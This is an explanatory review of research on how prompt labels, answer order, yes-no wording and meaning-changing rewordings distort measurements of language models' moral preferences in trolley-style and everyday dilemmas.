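Oh and Demberg gave the balanced dilemmas to eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open ones. Two versions of OLMo, an open research model, answered "Case 2" 99% and 96% of the time, and most of their AMCEs were close to zero. Counterbalancing had kept this label bias from looking like moral preferences, but that the models had barely responded to the dilemmas could be seen only by counting the labels.

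GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B leaned less toward one label and had clearer preferences. But many of these preferences differed substantially from those in the original study, and for fitness and swerving it was hard to say that the models preferred either side.

The researchers then varied the prompt for four open models without changing who would die. The table shows how often a model chose a different outcome than it had with the original prompt.

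| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(A)" and "(B)" replace "Case 1" and "Case 2" | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| The two outcomes swap places | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| The two labels swap places, so "Case 2" comes first | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| "Can you respond with one word only?" replaces the command | 69% | 9% | 30% | 11% |
| A double bar separates the instruction from the cases | 25% | 12% | 28% | 11% |

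A model that guessed would change half its answers. Llama 2 changed slightly more than half when only the labels changed.

Mistral's results show position bias, meaning that it mostly chose an outcome by where it appeared in the text. When the labels swapped places but the outcomes did not, it kept the same outcome 90% of the time. When the outcomes swapped places, it changed its choice of outcome 78% of the time. Oh and Demberg interpret this as a preference for a label, but a model that always chose the same label would have changed its choice of outcome in both tests.

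Some of these changes are random variation, because the temperature was 0.6. Oh and Demberg don't report how often answers changed when they repeated a prompt exactly. For Llama 3.1 70B the rate was probably no higher than 11%, the share of answers that changed when they added a double bar. The new labels therefore changed at least another 9% or so of its answers.

This result is less dramatic than it sounds, because people also change their answers. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's stability study, 14% of people changed sides on the average dilemma within about a week. Oh and Demberg argue that small changes to a prompt would not substantially affect people's moral views, but they tested no people, and order effects in philosophers' judgments suggest otherwise. The smaller models differed more clearly from people in how strongly their answers depended on labels and positions.

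The prompt had 16 versions. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 in 12.6% of dilemmas, Llama 3 8B in 1.3%, Mistral in five dilemmas out of 50,000 and Llama 2 in none. This test is demanding, because even a model with a 95% chance of keeping its original answer in each of the other 15 versions would give the same answer to all 16 only 46% of the time.

### Which preferences survived

To test which preferences were stable, Oh and Demberg selected, for each feature, about 1,000 dilemmas in which the groups differed only on that feature. They compared each model's answer to the original prompt with its two answers to a changed prompt, one under each set of labels, and counted a dilemma as inconsistent unless all three answers agreed. The table averages the results over seven changes to the prompt.

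| Feature | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 73% | 45% | 30% | 22% |
| Species | 88% | 56% | 36% | 16% |
| Status | 51% | 59% | 47% | 45% |
| Age | 90% | 54% | 56% | 59% |
| Fitness | 82% | 59% | 55% | 59% |
| Gender | 80% | 67% | 66% | 70% |

Oh and Demberg judge these figures against 50% and conclude that Llama 3 8B can't reliably distinguish the groups on any feature. But three random answers agree a quarter of the time, so a model that guessed would be inconsistent in 75% of dilemmas. By that standard, Llama 3 8B's inconsistency rate of 45% for number shows a weak preference.

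Llama 3.1 70B clearly kept its preferences for saving more lives and for saving humans over pets across the prompts. Nearly half of the remaining inconsistency came from prompts that put the second label first, an unusual format that may confuse the model. Without those prompts, inconsistency falls to 14% for number and 10% for species. Mistral had the same two preferences, but they were weaker. No model had a stable preference on gender, and preferences on age were almost as unstable, although sparing the young is one of the three strongest human preferences.

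A model might be inconsistent because it doesn't understand the task. To test this, Oh and Demberg wrote easy questions in which pedestrians die in one case and the car swerves and spares them in the other. Llama 3.1 70B chose the harmless case 99.7% of the time with "Case" labels and 97.7% with letters. Llama 2 did so 91% of the time with "Case" labels but only 53% with letters. Its answers of "(A)" or "(B)" are therefore almost no evidence of its moral preferences, since it couldn't reliably use those labels to choose the case where nobody died.

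Oh and Demberg conclude that the large model understood the task but failed at moral reasoning. The model may instead have had little or no preference between men and women, or between fit and large people, so that trivial details settled the answer when it had to choose. The German rules require indifference to such features, and few people would call it a failure of reasoning. The same model answered consistently on number and species, where it had a clear preference, which supports this explanation. An equality option would help to distinguish indifference from confusion.

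### What happens to refusals

All these studies analyze only answers that clearly choose one of the two cases. This hardly matters for GPT-4, which chose a case 95% of the time, because the missing 5% could reverse only AMCEs smaller than about 0.05. Llama 2 7B gave no valid answer in 20% of dilemmas, so the missing answers could reverse any AMCE below 0.25. Takemoto described several of this model's departures from human preferences as mild or subtle, so some of them may fall within that range.

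Suppose a model receives 100 age dilemmas. It refuses to choose in 80, spares the young in 18 and spares the old in two. Dropping the refusals gives an AMCE of 0.80, which suggests a very strong preference for the young. Counting each refusal as treating both groups equally gives an AMCE of 0.16. Readers can see the problem from the valid response rate, which is 20% in this example, but the distance from human preferences doesn't include that rate.

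In the first study, the larger 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chose a case in about 0% of dilemmas, so Takemoto left it out of the results. Oh and Demberg found the same, and report that it usually wrote "I cannot choose between the two cases". They consider this the best response for a model that can't make such judgements reliably. The ranking therefore leaves out the most cautious model but includes a model that answers "Case 2" to every dilemma, because that model has a perfect response rate.

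Pressing a model to answer doesn't necessarily reveal a preference. Oh and Demberg tried to prevent refusals by adding "Never ever start your response with 'I'" to the prompt. With letter labels, this instruction replaced Llama 2's refusals with "(B)", which the model chose in every valid answer regardless of the dilemma. Of these valid answers, 97% differed from those it had given to the original prompt.

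### Whether the later studies fixed the problem

Neither of the two larger studies mentions balancing the labels. bin Ahmad and Takemoto write that they followed their earlier method for generating dilemmas, and their paper came out only a month after Oh and Demberg's. In the 2026 paper, Takemoto also refers readers to the 2024 article for the method of generating dilemmas. Takemoto cites Oh and Demberg there only to acknowledge that different prompts might change the numbers, and expects the overall trend to remain the same. Unless Takemoto corrected the script without saying so, both studies used the unbalanced design.

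This could affect the scaling law as well as the scores of particular models. On balanced data, a model that always gives the same label has a distance of about 1.07 from human preferences, the same as a model that chooses at random. On the first study's data, its distance is at least 1.5, because always giving the same label creates false preferences that often contradict human ones. If small models depend more on labels than large ones do, as Oh and Demberg's few examples suggest, the unbalanced dilemmas increase small models' distance and make the benefit of size look larger.

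The fitted distances are consistent with this. Models with one billion parameters average about 1.4, further from people's preferences than a coin flip would be. Random answers alone can't put a model that far away, so its preferences must oppose people's, exaggerate them or follow a label. A leaning toward one label is the simplest explanation for many small models. It could also explain why their distances vary so much, since leaning toward one label produces the opposite preferences from leaning toward the other.

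Some effect of size would probably remain. Llama 3.1 70B was more consistent than the three smaller models about saving more lives and saving humans over pets, even though Oh and Demberg had balanced the dilemmas. Four models from three generations are too few to estimate the size of the effect. Takemoto could check it without new tests by recalculating the AMCEs, giving equal weight to the dilemmas in which each kind of group appears under "Case 1" and those in which it appears under "Case 2". That would work for the six main features and the law, but if one side always had the same label, it would not work for passengers against pedestrians or for swerving.

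These tests also provide little evidence about the newest models. About 95% of the configurations in the 2026 study were released in 2024 or 2025, and Oh and Demberg tested nothing newer than Llama 3.1, from 2024. Newer models may depend less on labels, but a small distance from human preferences on unbalanced dilemmas would not show that they do.

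## Yes-or-no questions and the preference for inaction

Oh and Demberg showed that a model's bias toward a label such as "Case 1" can look like a moral preference. "Yes" and "no" are also labels, but a bias toward either is harder to detect because the words also have meaning. If a model keeps answering "no" when asked whether to sacrifice one person for several, its answers may reflect an objection to the sacrifice, a preference for inaction, or a bias toward the word "no" whatever the question.

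Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that language models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Most of the models were also biased toward answering "no", while people were not. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, gave newer models nearly the same dilemmas to find out what this bias consists of.

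### Separating inaction from "no"

A standard trolley problem is a poor test of omission bias because diverting the trolley is both the action and the cost-benefit choice. A refusal could therefore come from a reluctance to act or from a rule against killing. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* avoids this problem by using realistic dilemmas in which the cost-benefit choice sometimes means acting and sometimes means holding back. Examples include buying stolen financial records to catch tax evaders, resigning from a laboratory that experiments on animals, and legalizing assisted suicide. The dilemmas are adapted from a collection by Körner and Deutsch, which is also the source of Cheung and colleagues' moral dilemmas.

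In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. A yes-or-no question about this dilemma can ask about either course of action.

| Respondent | "Do you leave the meeting to go and help?" | "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to help | Yes | No |
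| Wants to stay on the call | No | Yes |
| Leans toward "no" | No | No |

The respondent in the last row gives contradictory answers, one for staying on the call and one for leaving it. Researchers can detect this yes-no bias only by also asking the reversed question.

Somebody who consistently stays on the call may have an omission bias, or may just think the call matters more. To tell these apart, we need a second version in which helping takes no action. Suppose the call hasn't started and you are already sitting with your roommate, so helping means staying where you are. The table gives invented rates at which a model chooses to help.

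| Situation | "Yes" means helping | "No" means helping |
|---|---|---|
| Helping means leaving the call | 30% | 50% |
| Helping means staying with the roommate | 60% | 80% |

On average, the model helps 45% of the time when "yes" means helping and 65% when "no" means helping, a yes-no bias of 20 percentage points toward "no". It helps 40% of the time when helping requires action and 70% when it doesn't, an omission bias of 30 points. A researcher who asked only the question in the top left cell would find that the model helps 30% of the time and might conclude that it is selfish, although it helps 55% of the time on average across all four cells.

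### Four studies of people and models

In their first study, Cheung and colleagues gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people from a representative US sample. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that 13 were moral dilemmas and nine were collective action problems, which set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether residents should save water in a drought. The researchers also tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1. They asked the models either to emulate a person's decision, which calls for a persona answer, or to advise on it, which is closer to asking for the model's own answer.

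In the collective action problems, the models chose the altruistic option more often than people did. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so strict respect for rules can't explain the pattern.

The preregistered second study had 474 participants (490 in an earlier preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*). Cheung and colleagues rewrote the dilemmas so that the same course of action was sometimes the "yes" answer and sometimes the "no". The stronger omission bias appeared again, and most models also leaned toward "no". In the preprint, GPT-4o was the exception.

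The third study, also preregistered, used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers presented these to 491 people and to the models, asking in some versions about doing something and in others about not doing it. The models again showed both biases. The table lists the rates that 404 Media reports for people and models.

| Measure | People | Four language models |
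|---|---|---|
| Chose the altruistic option when it meant acting | About half the time | About half the time |
| Chose the altruistic option when it meant doing nothing | About half the time | 99.25% on average |
| Yes-no bias in the everyday dilemmas | 4.6 percentage points | 9.8 to 33.7 points, depending on the model |

In the first two rows, the models were no more willing than people to help when helping took action, but almost always willing when it didn't. If the collective action problems in the first study follow this pattern, the models' apparent altruism there depends on how many of the problems let them be generous by doing nothing.

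*OMIT the Action* (2026) criticizes the evidence on omission bias for using only 13 paired vignettes and a few model families. It also objects that the dilemmas come from studies of people, without an explicit procedure for choosing ones likely to produce the bias. A larger sample of people would not solve these problems. But the results were consistent across historical and everyday dilemmas, which is some reassurance that they don't depend on a few unusual stories.

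The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The first, the pretrained version, had only learned to predict text. Developers had trained the second to work as a chatbot, and researchers had trained the third, Centaur, on data from psychology experiments. According to Dolan, only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes-no biases.

This suggests that chatbot training causes the biases, though the comparison covers only one model family. A pretrained model that answered almost at random would also show neither bias, so its result means little unless its answers otherwise depended on the dilemmas. Centaur was trained to imitate people, which may be why neither bias was strong in it, since people showed no comparable yes-no bias and a weaker omission bias than the chatbots did. Chatbot training could still plausibly produce a yes-no bias, because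 developers often train models on people's ratings of their replies, and a rater who sees one reply at a time can find "no" a reasonable answer to both "Do you leave?" and "Do you stay?". Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that such ratings are not enough to detect these biases and that developers should test for inconsistent answers directly.

### Verdict, word and position

Huang accepts that models' answers shift toward "no" and asks what explains the shift. Suppose the question is "Do you approve of buying the stolen records? Answer yes or no." A reply of "no" rejects the purchase, uses the word "no", and picks the option printed last. A model biased toward any one of these will give the same reply, so repeating the question won't show which bias produced it.

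Huang's tests use 20 dilemmas, 19 of them with the story texts from the 2025 study. The main analysis leaves out two dilemmas about a veterinarian, which several models refused to judge. The revised paper covers ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, most of them tested with different amounts of extended reasoning, for a total of 23 configurations. They received 1,353,104 prompts, nearly all in July and August 2026, each in a fresh conversation at a temperature of 1.

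The method starts by asking each question with "approve" and again with "oppose". Let p+ be the probability that the model makes the cost-benefit choice when "yes" expresses it, and p- the probability that it does so when "no" expresses it. Two formulas then separate the model's stance, z, from its bias, b:

z = p+ + p- - 1

b = p+ - p-

The stance ranges from -1 (the model always makes the rule choice) to +1 (it always makes the cost-benefit choice). The bias is positive when the model favors "yes" and negative when it favors "no".

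Suppose buying the stolen records is the cost-benefit choice. A model answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" 90% of the time, so p+ is 0.9. It answers "no" to "Do you oppose?" only 30% of the time, so p- is 0.3. Its stance is 0.9 + 0.3 - 1 = 0.2, a slight preference for buying the records, and its bias is 0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6, a strong tendency to answer "yes". The model would seem to approve overwhelmingly if it were asked only the first question, and to be opposed if it were asked only the second.

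b still combines the effect of the word "no" with the effect of its position, since "yes or no" always puts "no" last. Huang therefore repeats both questions with "no or yes". A preference for the word "no" shifts b the same way in both orders, while a preference for the last option shifts it in opposite directions. The average of the two values of b is therefore the effect of the word, and half their difference is the effect of position.

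The word "no" also expresses a negative verdict. To separate the word from the verdict, Huang uses arbitrary labels, telling the model to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no. Other prompts swap the letters' meanings or list "B" first. Combining two verbs, two meanings for the letters and two orders gives eight prompts for each dilemma. Huang averages over all eight and calls any remaining leaning toward affirmative answers "verdict attachment". This leaning can't come from the model's stance, a favorite letter or a favorite position.

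### Two models with different biases

With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has one of the largest biases on the ordinary yes-no test and GPT-5.6-Luna has one of the smallest. When the answer options are letters instead of the words "yes" and "no", GPT-5.6-Luna has the larger bias of the two.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Bias on the ordinary yes-no test | -0.91 | -0.08 |
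| Part due to the word | -0.70 | -0.03 |
| Part due to position | -0.21 | About -0.05 |
| Verdict attachment with letters | +0.04 | +0.42 |

Sonnet's bias of -0.91 means that it answered "no" to nearly everything. Averaged over the dilemmas, it made the cost-benefit choice at most 9% of the time when that required a "yes", and at least 91% of the time when that required a "no". Printing "no" first would still leave a bias of about -0.49, because the word has more influence than its position. When the options were labeled with letters, Sonnet barely favored either verdict, but it had a bias of about 0.40 toward one of the two letters. So it seems to favor particular answer labels rather than rejection itself.

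To separate the effect of the word from that of its position, Huang needs usable answers to all four matching versions of a question, and Sonnet gave them in only 42.6% of the sets. The results with letters rest on 11 of the 18 dilemmas. Missing answers alone would be hard pressed to explain a bias as large as Sonnet's, but its exact size and how it divides between word and position are uncertain.

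When the answers were letters, Luna gave the affirmative one about 71% of the time, even though it would pass an ordinary check for yes-no bias. Huang's averages imply that it affirmed about 57% of the "approve" questions and 85% of the "oppose" questions. If its answers were consistent, the two percentages would add up to 100. The result was similar with "1" and "2" (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39), so it doesn't depend on the letters.

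Luna's bias toward affirmative verdicts (+0.42) is surprisingly large given its small bias with real words. The ordinary test measures the effects of the word and the verdict together. If the two effects simply add, a bias of about -0.45 toward the word "no" must be offsetting the verdict bias. That calculation is probably too simple, because in Huang's tests with other answer words, Luna's word bias ran in the opposite direction from the other models'. Explaining what each letter means may itself change how the model interprets the question.

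Some other models show a weaker form of Luna's pattern. With reasoning off, verdict attachment was +0.26 in Claude Sonnet 5 and +0.22 in GPT-5.4-mini, but close to zero in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. The July version of the paper, which did not include Luna, found almost no verdict attachment in any frontier model. The revision therefore weakens the paper's original claim that the pull always follows the printed answer rather than the verdict.

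### Reversing the verb or the whole question

All these figures depend on the assumption that "oppose" is the opposite of "approve". But someone who is undecided neither approves nor opposes, and could reasonably answer "no" to both questions. Sonnet 4.5's answers may reflect only neutrality.

Huang gives several reasons to doubt this. The pull toward "no" collapses when letters replace the words, even though a neutral model would have the same reason to choose the letter that means no. Being undecided is also not enough to produce the bias, since Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini were both close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas, but only Sonnet had a large pull toward the word "no".

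Huang tested this more directly by retesting three models with pairs of opposite questions in the style of the 2025 study, such as "Do you leave?" and "Do you stay?". Neutrality doesn't explain answering "no" to both very well, since you have to do one or the other. Yet the bias grew, from -0.91 to -0.96 in Sonnet 4.5 and from -0.74 to -0.94 in Haiku 4.5.

When the whole question was reversed, Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with letters, from +0.39 to +0.13 with plus and minus signs, and from +0.38 to +0.07 with numerals. All three of the smaller figures are compatible with zero. The effect of the word strengthened from -0.03 to -0.29.

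Both results that made Luna unusual therefore depend on the words "approve" and "oppose". The tendency to affirm is real for those questions, because it appeared with all three pairs of labels, but it isn't a general tendency to agree. The near-zero result on the yes-no test also doesn't show that Luna is unbiased. Huang applies the +0.42 only to the version of the test that produced it.

Luna's answers also vary more when a prompt is repeated. When Huang sent the same prompts again after three to 14 days, Luna gave the same answer 85.6% of the time, compared with 98.8% for Sonnet 4.5 after about two weeks. The shifts in Luna's verdict attachment are much larger than this variation can explain, because its average stance on the repeated prompts hardly changed.

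### Graded ratings, balanced forms and free text

One way to avoid the problem is to ask for ratings instead of a yes or no. Huang asked models to rate how acceptable each course of action is, on scales of 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The 24 versions of each dilemma also vary the wording, whether high or low numbers mean more acceptable, and whether the model rates the action or its alternative. The stance is the difference between the two ratings divided by the length of the scale. If a model gives 7 out of 10 to buying the stolen records and 4 out of 10 to refusing them, its stance is +0.3.

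After Huang subtracted random noise, a model's ratings of the same dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between versions. In every configuration, the stances across dilemmas covered at least two thirds of the range from -1 to +1, so ratings of which actions were acceptable were fairly consistent between versions. Sonnet 4.5's stances ranged from -0.95 on a dilemma named after Robin Hood to +0.67 on another, although almost all its yes-no answers were "no".

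Repeating the same version would have missed most of the remaining inconsistency, because in the median configuration, random variation between repeated answers accounted for only about 10% of the variation between versions. Ratings also let a model express a tie by giving both options the same number. But consistent ratings aren't necessarily good judgements, and they may not be stable when the story changes, since Huang kept the stories fixed.

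Balanced forms keep the yes-no format but ask every question in both directions and both orders. A model that answers "no" every time then has p+ = 0 and p- = 1, so its stance is exactly zero on every dilemma, whatever its ratings would show. Sonnet 4.5 comes close to doing this. Balancing "yes" and "no" also fails to detect verdict attachment, so Huang recommends adding neutral labels.

The software that reads the answers can also introduce errors. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 used maximum reasoning, the strict version of Huang's program accepted only 65% of the model's yes-no answers. Almost all the rest were clear, but the program rejected them because the model had put the word in bold with a period. It rejected answers to some kinds of question more often than others, so dropping them could have biased the results. The main conclusions about this model still held when Huang included these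 answers.

The last remedy is to let the model answer in its own words and have a second model record the choice. Under one such prompt, the model must give "the single course of action you would take" and may not answer with yes, no or a letter. Huang collected 23,035 of these answers from 21 configurations. Judge models from two families both found a clear choice in 97.5% of them.

The two families agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored. They never assigned opposite choices to the same answer, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the model's answer made a choice. Swapping the order of the options shown to the judges reversed no choices in 2,257 comparisons. Huang read 120 difficult cases without seeing the judges' verdicts and disagreed with one judge about the direction of a choice only once.

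This is strong evidence that the transcription is accurate. The free-text choices also correlate with the ratings across the dilemmas (median 0.87), and equally well with the balanced yes-no answers, which is evidence that the transcription captures the model's stance. However, a prompt that begins "You must decide" still forces a choice, and a model with no real preference will usually name one course anyway. Free text removes the printed labels but does not show how strongly the model holds its view.

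The effect of extended reasoning varied by model. It reduced the ordinary yes-no bias by 0.70 in Sonnet 4.5 and by 0.31 in Haiku 4.5. In Luna, the ordinary bias stayed at about -0.08 at every level of reasoning, while the hidden verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22. In GPT-5.4-mini, the ordinary bias rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort. Models also don't always reason when asked to. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning in 96.5% of calls.

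### Close calls and clear cases

A small average bias can also mean that the dilemmas were easy for the model. Huang gives the probability of a cost-benefit choice as P = σ((θ ± m)/s), where θ is the stance from the graded ratings, m is how far the form of the question shifts it, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The value of s sets how sharply the choice depends on the stance. When s is small, even a slight preference nearly always decides the choice.

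Suppose a model has m = 0.3 and s = 0.3. On a dilemma where its stance is zero, it makes the cost-benefit choice 73% of the time under one form of the question and 27% under the other, a bias of 0.46. Where its stance is 0.9, the figures are 98% and 88%, a bias of 0.10. The model is equally susceptible to the form of the question in both cases, but in the second its preference is strong enough to determine most of its answers.

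GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash look equally unbiased on average, but they differ in how many dilemmas fall near their point of indifference, where bias should be easiest to see. GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning off, had 17 of the 18 dilemmas near that point and still showed almost no bias. Gemini 3 Flash had only three, and its fitted values suggest a bias toward the word "no" and an opposing bias toward the first option, which largely cancel out.

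Huang tested the formula's predictions on ten new dilemmas with Haiku 4.5. The predicted effects were -0.44 for the word and -0.37 for position, and the observed effects were -0.49 and -0.32. Predictions for single dilemmas were poor, and for position, assuming the same average as before would have been slightly more accurate. The formula reasonably explains why bias is concentrated in close calls, but it is not yet a reliable way to correct a particular answer.

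### How the 2025 findings hold up

The yes-no bias is still present in newer models. In the test that reversed whole questions, Huang also used the original questions from the 2025 study, paired with their own reversals or with new ones in the same style. Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both versions 86 percentage points more often than it answered "yes" to both. The difference was 58 points for Haiku 4.5 and 33 for Luna, though Luna's figure is unreliable because its answers to an unchanged control question had also drifted.

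But in the July version of the paper, the ordinary yes-no bias was substantial only in the Claude models, and was below 0.04 in GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models. Where the bias occurs, it is poor evidence of the model's moral views, since graded ratings of the same dilemmas are fairly stable. A model's "no" to a single question is weak evidence of disapproval, and almost no evidence in the case of Sonnet 4.5.

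Huang did not set out to measure omission bias, but the published ratings allow a rough check because they cover five dilemmas in both "action" and "omission" versions, in which the cost-benefit choice means acting or holding back, respectively. Averaged over the ten models at their lowest tested level of reasoning, the stance on assisted suicide rises from 0.36 in the action version to 0.58 in the omission version. On a dilemma about an endowment it rises from -0.40 to 0.23, and on the other three it changes by less than 0.1.

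The endowment result probably comes more from other differences between the two stories. Huang rewrote its omission version so that somebody has to sign the decision, and the average stance was then 0.07, much closer to 0.23 than to -0.40. So models still show a modest preference for inaction when they give ratings, but it varies between dilemmas. The models and the method of answering had both changed since 2025, so this check can't show which change accounts for the weaker effect.

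Huang's work also doesn't settle how models compare with people, because Huang tested no human participants and used the choice rates from the 2025 study only as reference points. The models' ratings follow those rates moderately well, with an average squared correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.67 between pairs of model configurations.

The human yes-no bias of 4.6 points is also a total, so it could hide opposing effects, as Gemini 3 Flash's did. In written surveys, people tend to favor the first option, whereas the models with a large position effect in Huang's tests favored the last. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet exactly the same questions and answer formats as people to keep the comparison direct, but the same printed order can still push people one way and a model the other. Removing that effect from the comparison requires asking both people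 and models the question in both orders.

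## Rewording that changes the meaning

Labels, printed order and the words "yes" and "no" can all change a language model's answer even when the facts of a dilemma stay the same. A model can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the same answer when the facts change. For example, most people who support a campaign to free wrongly convicted prisoners would object if the prisoners were guilty. A model that approves of both campaigns looks consistent, but its answers don't reflect whether the prisoners are guilty.

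This failure matters most when researchers want to use models in place of human participants, because a psychology experiment usually changes one detail and measures how the answers change.

### The proposal to replace some participants

In July 2023, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's moral judgements with people's in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* The 464 scenarios came from five published papers and included yelling at a server, stealing a parking space and saving someone from an oncoming car. After seeing 16 examples, the model rated each scenario on a scale from very immoral to very moral. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with the average human ratings, and the correlation stayed above 0.93 across genders and age groups.

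They proposed using models to try out ideas, pilot new questions and cross-check results after collecting human data, which is more modest than the title suggests. They expected models to do best when judgements depend on obvious features, such as intentional damage to a vulnerable victim, and worse when intuitions compete. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. They also wrote that each model can act as only one participant, and that human participants are "safe for now". Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, replied that human subjects are indispensable in various ways.

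A model's ratings can also correlate highly with human ratings and still differ greatly from them. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) cites a preregistered study by Grizzard and colleagues in which the correlation was almost perfect, but the model's ratings differed from the human averages on most scenarios and covered a much narrower range.

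### Thirty scenarios with a few words changed

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues tested the match between human and model ratings more strictly in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They reworded 30 of the 464 scenarios, keeping most of the words but changing the meaning. They recruited 400 people in the United States and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original or the reworded scenarios, from -4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The researchers told both people and models that some behaviors would seem bizarre and asked them to rate these anyway.

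The table shows four of the pairs, with average ratings before and after the change.

| Original | Reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 to -1.35 | 3.86 to 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | Traps to kill rats | -2.78 to 1.24 | -3.96 to -1.59 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | -2.94 to 0.48 | -3.90 to -3.82 |
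| Helping a man in a wheelchair cross a busy intersection | Helping him into a busy intersection | 3.32 to 1.76 | 3.76 to 3.60 |

The rats changed GPT-4o-mini's rating, but the model still rated the traps as unethical. People's average rating changed sign in eight of the 30 pairs, while GPT-4o-mini's never did.

The next table gives each model's correlation with people and the average size of its change in rating. For people, the average change was 2.20 points. The last row, calculated from the published human averages, is a simple rule for comparison. It ignores the rewording and rates a scenario 1 if people approved of the original version and -1 otherwise.

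| Rater | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| Simple rule | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0 |

The rule's correlation of 0.99 shows how easy the original test was. People rated every original scenario either above 2.3 or below -1.9 on average, so anything that can tell good deeds from bad ones gets a nearly perfect correlation. On the reworded scenarios, the two OpenAI models did about as well as a rule that doesn't use the new words. Llama and Centaur, the version of Llama trained on data from psychology experiments, did somewhat better. Centaur's extra training made no visible difference here.

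The evidence that models are more rigid than people is weaker for Llama and Centaur than for GPT-4o-mini. The correlation between ratings of the original and reworded scenarios was 0.54 for people, 0.80 for Llama, 0.83 for Centaur and 0.99 for GPT-4o-mini. After correction for the number of tests, the correlations for Llama and Centaur don't differ significantly from the human one. But each model's agreement with people fell significantly after the rewording.

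People's ratings are an imperfect standard too. On average, people still approved of helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection, which suggests that many of them read "across". The AI company Imbue found a high error rate among human evaluators in a similar test, often because they misread the scenario. But someone who misses the changed word will rate the reworded scenario like the original, as GPT-4o-mini did, so misreading probably makes the gap between people and models look smaller than it is.

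### Memorized scenarios or careless reading

Schröder and colleagues suggest that the models did well on the original scenarios because their training data contained those sentences or very similar ones. Because a language model learns from sequences of words, they expect it to treat a new sentence like the old sentence with the most similar wording, even if the two have opposite meanings. Dillion and colleagues had run checks to make sure GPT-3.5 had not simply memorized the scenarios.

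Memorization could explain these results, but so could careless reading. A model that had never seen the scenarios could still get 0.99 on the originals by sorting good deeds from bad, then fail on the reworded ones by giving too much weight to a word like "traps" and too little to "rats". To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to test pairs in which both versions are new. If models were just as rigid with those, memorized scenarios could not be the reason.

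The choice of model probably matters too. When Imbue reran its reworded scenarios with GPT-4, it got most of them right, though it wrongly labeled one inch to the right of the bridge of the nose a safe place to poke. All four models in the 2025 study date from 2024 or earlier or build on one that does. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 30 pairs on newer models, so it would be risky to assume that current ones make the same mistakes.

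A model that reads better would not necessarily be a better substitute for people. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports a large study in which the training that turns a raw model into an assistant made it worse at imitating people, and this effect grew with each new generation. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) cites a more favorable result from Lutz and colleagues, who found that careful prompts and matching demographics let some models approximate the spread of human answers on several social-science tasks.

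### Why a test needs both kinds of rewording

GPT-4o-mini's correlation of 0.99 between the two versions would be an excellent result if the rewordings had been paraphrases. But the rewordings changed the meaning, so the answers should have changed too, and the high correlation counts as a failure.

In an invented example, researchers give three models 100 yes-or-no dilemmas. Each dilemma also has a paraphrase and a version in which one changed fact leads nearly everyone to reverse their answer.

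| Model | Changes its answer after a paraphrase | Changes its answer after a changed fact |
|---|---|---|
| Always says "yes" | 0% | 0% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% |
| Responds to the facts, with some noise | 10% | 80% |

The model that always says "yes" would rank best of the three in a study that used only paraphrases, but well below the guessing model in one that used only changed facts. The difference between the two columns is zero for both of these models and 70 percentage points for the third, so it identifies the model that responds to the facts. The direction of the change also matters. A model that approves of traps for cats but not for rats responds to the changed fact, but its answers are the opposite of most people's.

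*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Trivial edits, such as a different weather detail, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is about what chance would produce, since the models' verdicts varied on 4% to 13% of conflicts even when the original prompt was repeated. Retelling the story from another point of view, without the forum's jargon, changed 24.3%.

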